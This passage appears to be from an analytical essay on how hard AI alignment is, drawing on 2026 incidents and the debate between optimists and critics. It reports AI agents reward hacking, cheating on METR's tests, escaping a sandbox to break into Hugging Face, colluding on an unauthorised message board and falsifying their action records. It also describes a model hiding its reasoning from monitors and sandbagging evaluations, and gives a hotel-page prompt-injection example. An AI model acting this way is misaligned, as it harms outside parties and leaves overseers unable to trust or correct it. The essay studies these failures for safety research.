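He agrees that no single model is likely to be able to seize power, but he thinks developers could waste their second chance without knowing it. Developers will probably use each model to help design its successor. A misaligned model could then quietly sabotage the safety research, or pass its own goals on to the successor, and leave any takeover attempt to later, more capable models. Some of this sabotage might take little effort, since reversing the sign on an experimental result would be enough to mislead a research team.

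Garriga-Alonso expects that a model that tried this would reveal it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Hubinger doubts it, because reversing a sign takes hardly any reasoning. Another researcher thought this conceded too much, because a model that can't write anything down about its plot can do far less damage, and a laboratory that checks results several times and sets traps would force it to plan more carefully. Developers can learn from a visible failure, such as a collapsed bridge, but here the safety of repeated attempts depends on how well they can detect a failure that looks like success. They had little practical experience of that when Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger were writing.

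Detecting misalignment may not be enough either. Hubinger can imagine developers knowing reliably that a model is misaligned but having no good way to fix it. The obvious remedy would be to train the model until the detector no longer flags it, but many of Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie undetected when trained this way.

Byrnes grants Pope and Belrose an easy technical solution for the sake of argument, but he still considers an AI takeover likely because not everyone would use that solution. He expects some people to build an AI that pursues one result above all else, because they badly want that result. Others will think it wrong to build only obedient machines, or will trust a safeguard that does not work.

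Hubinger borrows a scale from his colleague Chris Olah that ranks how hard alignment might be, from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to proving a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily see, he puts the work at the steam-engine end and does not expect them to fail. Almost all of Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from faults of this kind. Hubinger thinks alignment may still be as hard as Apollo, and that experience with models up to late 2025 had done little to rule this out.

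## Which failures in models' behaviour do they still count as unsolved?

Boaz Barak bases his complaint that alignment is improving too slowly partly on three problems that developers had not fully solved by early 2026: vulnerability to hostile inputs, dishonesty and reward hacking. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he added that developers must learn to monitor and align systems made up of vast numbers of agents, since most alignment work still focuses on one model in one conversation. Garriga-Alonso had written a few months earlier that jailbreaks and reward hacking would shrink as models improved. Between June and September 2026, several test results and one serious incident challenged both views.

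### The faults on Barak's list

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended when somebody has designed its input to make it misbehave. Jailbreaks are the best-known failure of this kind, but Barak was more worried about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on his blog Windows on Theory, he argued that a hostile user of a chatbot could at worst extract information that is also available online. An agent, by contrast, takes in material from many parties with conflicting interests. Suppose an agent is booking a trip, and a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions to send the customer's passport details to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it harms a customer who did nothing wrong and may never find out. Researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection.

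A model is dishonest, rather than mistaken, when it has the right information and misreports it. For example, a coding agent might report that its program passed every test when it never ran them. Dishonesty makes the other faults harder to deal with, because people often rely on an agent's own account to learn what it did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with an old example and a new one. About ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game found that it could score by collecting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. More recently, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the system that tested its work, used it to reach the original package, and copied that into its submission, which received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent considered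 whether this was allowed and decided that it only needed a solution.

A system of many agents can have faults that don't show up in any single agent. For example, a purchasing agent might need approval to spend more than £1,000, and a second agent might tell it that a larger purchase is approved because a third agent asked for it urgently. Someone who read each agent's record separately might find nothing alarming, even though no person agreed to the purchase.

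Barak judges all this by the reliability that dangerous work requires. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but he points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. He sees some truth in the idea that AI safety will take care of itself, because nobody can make much use of an unsafe agent. But AI is moving much faster than aviation did, and it has no single measure of success comparable to a safe landing. If an AI company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day, a fault that appears in one task out of 10,000 would occur a thousand times a day.

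### Why the absence of scheming matters

Barak believes that people can already no longer reliably supervise AI on a large scale. Alignment could have stopped improving at that point, since people can't give useful feedback on work they can't check. He argues that it kept improving partly because developers can use models to monitor other models. They can do this because models show no very significant scheming (hiding their real aims from their overseers) or collusion (helping one another against their overseers). He calls this absence perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far, and sees reason to hope that it will last.

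Barak also describes what would happen if models did scheme. Models can already often tell when they are being tested. A scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so developers would struggle even to measure its alignment, let alone improve it. Barak plans to use more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and cooperation between agents through many rounds of experiments. Scheming would badly undermine that plan, because developers can't learn anything from an experiment if the model can fake the result.

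Garriga-Alonso was less worried about the visible faults. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he said he had seen much less reward hacking than he would have expected from reinforcement learning, and that every release seemed to reduce it. Models also admit to cheating when asked, and say it is bad. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers told a model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model then developed less misbehaviour of other kinds, which suggested to him that hacking leads to other misbehaviour mainly when a model comes to see itself as bad. He guessed that AI companies were already using models to catch their own cheating.

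He answered the objection that models behaved well only because they were too weak to take over. He argued that models that weak would also be unable to hide their plotting, so it would show in their chain of thought. Nobody had seen any of them plan a takeover there.

METR (2025) had drawn a less comforting conclusion from similar behaviour, which it attributed to misalignment. It found that models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. A model that admits it did wrong clearly understands what people wanted. This supports Garriga-Alonso's view that pretraining teaches models about human values, but it also shows that a model may know those values and act against them.

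### A model that cheated too much to measure

METR ran into the problem again in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

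| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but its standard test could no longer show this because the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. Reward hacking had started to interfere with the measurements developers use to decide how dangerous a model is.

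GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested in this way. METR warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate, so comparisons between models are inexact. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Garriga-Alonso's impression that each release reduced the problem. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. Barak wanted developers to watch for this kind of collusion, even on a small scale.

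METR was still partly reassured, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR thought that worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably have come to light too. It credited OpenAI with widely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training against the chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. On this reasoning, a much better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that outsiders cannot settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

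OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, partly by exploiting previously unknown security flaws, and some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several company credentials.

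METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the Hugging Face attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt found that separate agents had discovered one another and formed large teams. About 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, contrasts these findings with more ordinary explanations, such as a test designed for several agents.

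Hugging Face at first concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, came to a different view. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved that way. They therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

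OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents attacked a real company without improving their scores. Developers usually fight reward hacking by finding and closing loopholes in a scoring rule. Here the agents were responding to a rule that did not exist, so work on the real rule could not have revealed what they were about to do.

The incident also shows how a group can lead individual agents to act against their own objections. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. One agent wrote that it should not do real harm to outside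 systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took the message as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and agents vetoed a peer's proposal to write to the owner of a dataset.

#### Was it scheming?

At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, which falls short of a secret plan against humanity. They left their chains of thought alone, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not check them.

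But the agents thought the scorer was itself an AI model that would read their transcripts. Barak sees it as good news that models can stand in for human supervisors in this kind of work. If agents are willing to deceive an AI supervisor but not a human one, their honesty with humans gives little reassurance to a company that relies on AI for most of its supervision.

METR's investigation ran into a milder version of the problem. METR had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had played a minor part in the incident. LessWrong's discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* quotes a footnote about an agent that had submitted a malicious change under an innocent description. The model analysing the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second opinion, another analysing agent suggested that the first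 might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no outright lies and had no specific evidence that either analysing agent had played down the deception on purpose, but an overseer that excuses misconduct by similar models could still do much of the damage of a colluding one.

The investigators mainly covered 7 to 13 July, though agents had used message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They could not question the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. Their agreement with OpenAI barred them from asking whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions. Several commenters on LessWrong objected to these terms, and one said that OpenAI had gained the appearance of an independent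 investigation without the substance. Other evidence points to a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. It also resists jailbreaks and prompt injections much better.

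These results agree with Garriga-Alonso's forecast that such faults would shrink as models became more capable. But OpenAI attributes Astra's greater robustness to new safety training. That explanation fits FAR.AI's earlier finding that size alone did not reliably protect models.

OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

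This is close to the situation METR had described in June, when it said that better behaviour might make it more worried. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour a monitor catches. If a monitor catches 90% of 200 bad acts, it raises 180 flags. The number falls to 90 if the model commits only 100 such acts, but also if it still commits 200 and the monitor catches only 45%, so the flag count alone is not enough to show whether the model is behaving better or the monitor is missing more.

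There is good reason to prefer the happier explanation, because Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers instructed it to, and OpenAI has no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A model can be able to hide things without being inclined to. But in 2025 Garriga-Alonso treated an honest-looking chain of thought as good evidence because he thought models were not smart enough to fake one, and that inference is weaker for Astra.

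Some OpenAI researchers had foreseen this risk. Gizmodo notes that several, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had put their names to a mid-2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets it pass information through the same parts of the network several times before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all.

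OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating it. It monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside users, which takes considerable computing power, but it also sees a need for ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

### The case for treating these as engineering faults

The best argument for the optimists is that OpenAI ran the July test without most of its usual protections. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get in ChatGPT. Barak had argued in 2025 that detection matters more than prevention, quoting a colleague's remark that burglar alarms protect houses better than locks do. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running during the July test.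 When OpenAI applied its current monitors to the records afterwards, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The test itself also provoked the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that impossible tasks are a standard way of getting a model to cheat, and called for ExploitGym to be retired. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won’t hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi says OpenAI should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new capability, instead of judging it only once, at the start.

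OpenAI's proposed remedies closely match the faults. It is training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems broken, to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks. This is the patient, experimental work that Barak, who works at OpenAI, had called for in March, and it requires no new theory of alignment. His list of unsolved faults had covered nearly everything that went wrong. In METR's account, the agents were trying to pass a test rather than seeking power for its own sake.

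### The case against the optimists' general claim

Critics can accept these facts and still ask why the agents needed so many restraints. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents more often probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access and more often communicated without permission. OpenAI says that the training then reinforced the probing, and it believes that the unauthorised communication began as an unintended extension of training in legitimate teamwork. Garriga-Alonso's central observation was that more reinforcement learning kept making models better at following their developers' intentions, but some of the reinforcement learning in this run had the opposite effect.

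The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If one agent in ten would attack outside systems without safeguards, and one in a thousand with them, a test with 30,000 agents would still include about 30 attackers. In July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and shared them, and hundreds of agents made use of the results. The agents' average behaviour may matter less than what the worst-behaved agent can persuade the others to do.

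Barak also argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, provided that aligned systems commanded more resources than misaligned ones. He compared such a superintelligence to North Korea, which might have conquered the world two centuries ago with its present weapons but is poor and isolated today. This argument is harder to defend when thousands of agents may be copies of one model, without the different rulers and interests that countries have. Whatever leads one agent astray is likely to affect most of the others.

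Garriga-Alonso's confidence in computer security also now looks misplaced. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argued that data-centre security was not a real problem, because companies could isolate their programs and would then have few serious weaknesses left. OpenAI had isolated its agents and tested the setup, but they still escaped through a service it had left open so that they could install software.

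Paul Christiano sees the incidents as part of a larger danger. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" among his reasons for fearing a catastrophic loss of control very soon (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports Christiano's view that reinforcement learning can reward agents for seeking power and concealing what they do, and that recent incidents make this more than a theoretical risk. Greenblatt had earlier made a related argument, summarised in *Monday AI Radar 22*, that the everyday misalignment of current models could become catastrophic if developers do not fix it.

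An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how the models behave when they think nobody is watching. Models will then seem more and more aligned whether or not they are. If this is right, the condition that Barak feared is arriving even without proof of scheming, because a good test result would no longer be strong evidence of alignment.

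The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees significant results from the company's alignment training but believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thinks the harder problem is getting models to apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations, and to hold to them whether or not they believe people are watching.

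The events of 2026 are stronger evidence against Garriga-Alonso's forecast than against Barak's. Reward hacking did not shrink with every release, and by July it had led agents to attack a real company. Astra's results suggest that targeted training can reduce such faults, as Barak would expect. The year's events do not refute the claim that models mostly try to do what developers want, since the agents that behaved worst were running under unusual conditions and some of them still refused. But Barak's optimism depends on being able to trust one model's report on another. Developers have less reason for that trust now than when he wrote, because METR's analysing agents made excuses for the agents they were reading about, and Astra can hide more of its reasoning.

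## Could competition make developers give up oversight that works?

OpenAI believes its current monitors would have given early warning of the attack on Hugging Face, but it was not running them during that test. Competition could also leave working checks unused, if developers who know how to check their systems decide they can't do so and keep up with their rivals. People who expect alignment to be easy can share this fear, because it doesn't depend on a scheming model or an unsolved technical problem.

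### How checks wear away

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 50 changes to its software each day, and its engineers have time to review 60 carefully. Review then hardly slows the company. A year later the agents propose 500 changes a day, some of them the result of long stretches of work that no engineer can follow in an afternoon. The company could hire many more reviewers or limit the agents to what its staff can review. It could also review only one change in ten, or have a second AI do the reviewing. A rival that does either of the last two will release its next product sooner, and customers will notice the release long before they notice that the changes were reviewed less carefully.

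Oversight can shrink gradually without anyone deciding to abolish it. A developer might cut a two-week test to one week because a competitor has announced a launch, or its engineers might raise the threshold on a monitor that produces too many false alarms. Usually nothing goes wrong after such a cut, which makes the next one look safe. Each developer may prefer that all of them keep their checks, but still cut its own because it cannot count on the others to keep theirs.

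Ajeya Cotra, who funded AI safety research for years and now works at METR, described the same pressure to Wiblin in October 2025. She said people can only manage and check work at a limited speed, so extremely fast progress would require AI systems to do most of the managing and checking. She would like companies to report what share of their code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A rising share would show that the systems were becoming more capable and that people were deferring to them more.

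A good automated reviewer may catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss, so handing review to an AI does not always weaken oversight. It does if the company makes the change to save time, before it knows how far it can trust the reviewer. Cotra's figure would not distinguish these cases, but it would show outsiders how quickly people were leaving the process. Companies resist publishing such information, partly for competitive reasons.

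### A two-developer example

An example with invented numbers shows when competition leads developers to drop a safety check and when it does not. Two equal developers each decide whether to keep a careful review of their AI's work. Keeping it costs a developer c. A developer that cuts its review while the other keeps it wins business worth 1.5c from its rival. Each developer that cuts its review also makes a serious accident more likely. This added risk imposes an expected loss of d = 2 on both, because an accident at one company can damage the whole industry.

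| Choices | Results if review is expensive (c = 2) | Results if review is cheap (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the review | −2 each | −0.5 each |
| One cuts, one keeps | +1 for the one that cuts, −7 for the other | −1.25 for the one that cuts, −3.25 for the other |
| Both cut the review | −4 each | −4 each |

When review is expensive and the rival keeps its own, a developer gets −2 by keeping review and +1 by cutting it, since it then spends nothing on review, takes 3 from the rival and expects to lose 2 to accidents. If the rival cuts review, the developer gets −7 by keeping it and −4 by cutting it. Cutting is better in both cases, so both developers cut and get −4 each, although each would have got −2 if both had kept review. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When review is cheap, keeping it is better whatever the rival does, so both developers keep it without needing a law or a promise.

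Cutting the reviews changes a developer's own result by 2.5c − d, whatever its rival does. It saves the cost c, improves the developer's trade with its rival by 1.5c and adds d in accident losses. With d = 2, a developer gains by cutting the reviews once c rises above 0.8, but the two developers together are better off with the reviews until c reaches 4. Between those values, each developer does best for itself by cutting the reviews, but both end up worse off than if they had both kept them.

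If present training methods make alignment cheap, as the optimists believe, developers may stay below the threshold more of the time, where keeping the check is in their own interest. But c is the cost of checking a system, and a model that was cheap to align may still be expensive to check. That cost can also rise as agents take on longer tasks, even if the models behave no worse.

A developer may also misjudge d. Suppose both developers think their models behave so well that d is only 1, when it is 2. They will then cut even the cheap review, because 2.5 × 0.5 is 1.25, which is more than 1, and both will end at −4 instead of −0.5. Confidence in alignment could cause this mistake, so cheap alignment weakens the fear of competition but does not remove it.

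Unlike the developers in the example, real developers face the choice repeatedly. One that sees its rival cutting corners can respond, and the prospect of a response may keep both careful. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it gets harder as the number of developers grows, as it is now. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave pointed out that three companies had spent the year overtaking one another, with several others close behind, even though single training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of those others publicly release their models' weights. Gleave said that "we're only as safe as the least safe model" for many risks, especially misuse.

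### When AI does the research

Cotra expects the pressure to be greatest once AI systems can do most AI research themselves. The major AI companies all have roughly the same plan for that period, which is to shift much of this new labour from making AI more capable to making it safe. Cotra thinks the principle is sound, though critics find it absurd to rely on the source of the danger for protection. She notes that cars helped the police as well as criminals. Like Pope and Belrose, she is "fundamentally fairly optimistic" about having each generation of systems help control the next.

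She worries that there may be little time. Society had decades to adapt to cars, but the period in which AI can do useful safety research and has not yet transformed everything might last six years, or only one. Introducing the interview, Wiblin noted that no company had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour, and suggested that competitive pressure at that point "could be irresistible".

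Once AI speeds up AI research, each hour a company spends on safety is an hour not spent building a better AI researcher, which would have sped up all its later work. So companies will be able to do the most safety research just when doing it would delay their other work the most. Gleave raised the further difficulty that companies can measure progress in capabilities more easily than progress in alignment. They might therefore find that they can trust their coding agents with capabilities work but not with alignment work, and the race would then speed up capabilities much more than safety.

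Cotra's argument is a forecast that nobody could test in late 2025. A year later, the conditions she described were closer to being met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary policy that defined levels of dangerous AI capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an outside research organisation, explains that Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put the protections for the next level in place before reaching it. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did.

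Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blamed "a collective action problem", which is close to the situation in the example. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeats, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

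The new policy lists both what Anthropic will do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a system should make a strong argument that nobody, not even the best-equipped states or the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises several protective measures, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and having AI search them for problems. It says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

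Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the policy still contained an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

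In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It said tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, which was not enough to show whether the danger was low or high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. It had managed its existing protections alone at a reasonable cost, but the later ones might be impossible without help. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

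The change is good evidence that competition can lead a company to drop a safety promise. It is weaker evidence that competition has led one to give up oversight, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But the old pledge mattered mainly for a time when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. Other companies' promises to stop might be withdrawn for the same reasons.

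### What the pauses of 2026 amounted to

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training or testing after their agents broke into outside systems. A simple model of the race, in which every developer always takes the faster course, would not have predicted these pauses.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after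 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI said it had used the pause in training well, but outsiders could not confirm how well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

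Anthropic's next delay was longer and did not follow an emergency. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up half of Anthropic's lead.

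Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January, and Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of the company's technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were to follow.

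Competition continued during the delay. Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and continued smaller research projects. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both companies kept releasing leading models after September and said they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop. It adds that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors did not visibly punish the company for slowing down, though one day's trading in a volatile new share is weak evidence.

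Other motives may have helped. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record. A company with that much new money, under close public attention and with stricter laws in prospect, may find a six-week delay easier to accept than a poorer rival would. The pauses show that leading developers can slow down for a while when they feel exposed, but not that any of them could do so for a year or while a careless rival was catching up.

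### Amodei's call for coordination

Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, agrees with much of this account. In September he called for the industry to slow down improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He described the models of 2026 as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believed an extra year or two of study before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

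His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check what the company did. Anthropic committed to only this step without waiting for anyone else. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He expected parts of this to be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

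Embedded evaluators could help developers check whether their rivals are showing restraint, a problem that the two-developer example leaves out. Developers can reward one another for restraint only if they can see it, and each company has an incentive to claim more care than it takes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's hope that companies could set voluntary standards while laws were being written, and that evaluators would make this go better. But in the expensive case, a developer that can see its rival keeping the review still gains by cutting its own, unless it expects the rival to retaliate.

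Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said that his company would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would help against misuse by customers, but it would not stop a company from using its best models internally to build better ones, which is the danger Cotra emphasised.

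Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* treated the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also mentions another reading, that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Some doubts were older. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down".

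A company might offer to pause only under conditions that nobody was likely to meet because it wanted to keep racing, or because it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but expected to lose by going first. Its motives show more clearly in actions that put it at a disadvantage, so the November delay is better evidence of sincerity than either essay.

In the November proposals, Amodei suggested that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help develop its successors, so that researchers could examine it first. Anthropic itself would try a wait of 14 days. The company calls its own version an experiment and a first step, so caution about an untried rule may explain part of the difference. The example would also lead one to expect this difference from a developer that values the check but would be at too great a disadvantage if it alone adopted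 the full wait.

### Customers, recruits and courts

Competition can also lead developers to adopt safety methods. Gleave observed that all developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, though no law requires it, because a model without it would be at a disadvantage. He wants safety researchers to aim for methods good enough that companies would adopt them for the same reason. AI companies have already worked hard to stop coding agents from cheating on their tasks, because an agent that cheats is less useful to the customer. If a review makes the product better, the review's true cost c may be very low or even negative.

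However, buyers can only choose a model for qualities they can see. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it did not lie to them about having finished a task, but they have no easy way to compare models on this. Reliable public comparisons might therefore do more to make models honest than appealing to companies' consciences.

More broadly, Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a commercial "race to the bottom is very real", but thinks that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

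This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the general mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its safety measures. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise other developers' standards, which also encourages them to race toward superintelligence. He doesn't think the benefits justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

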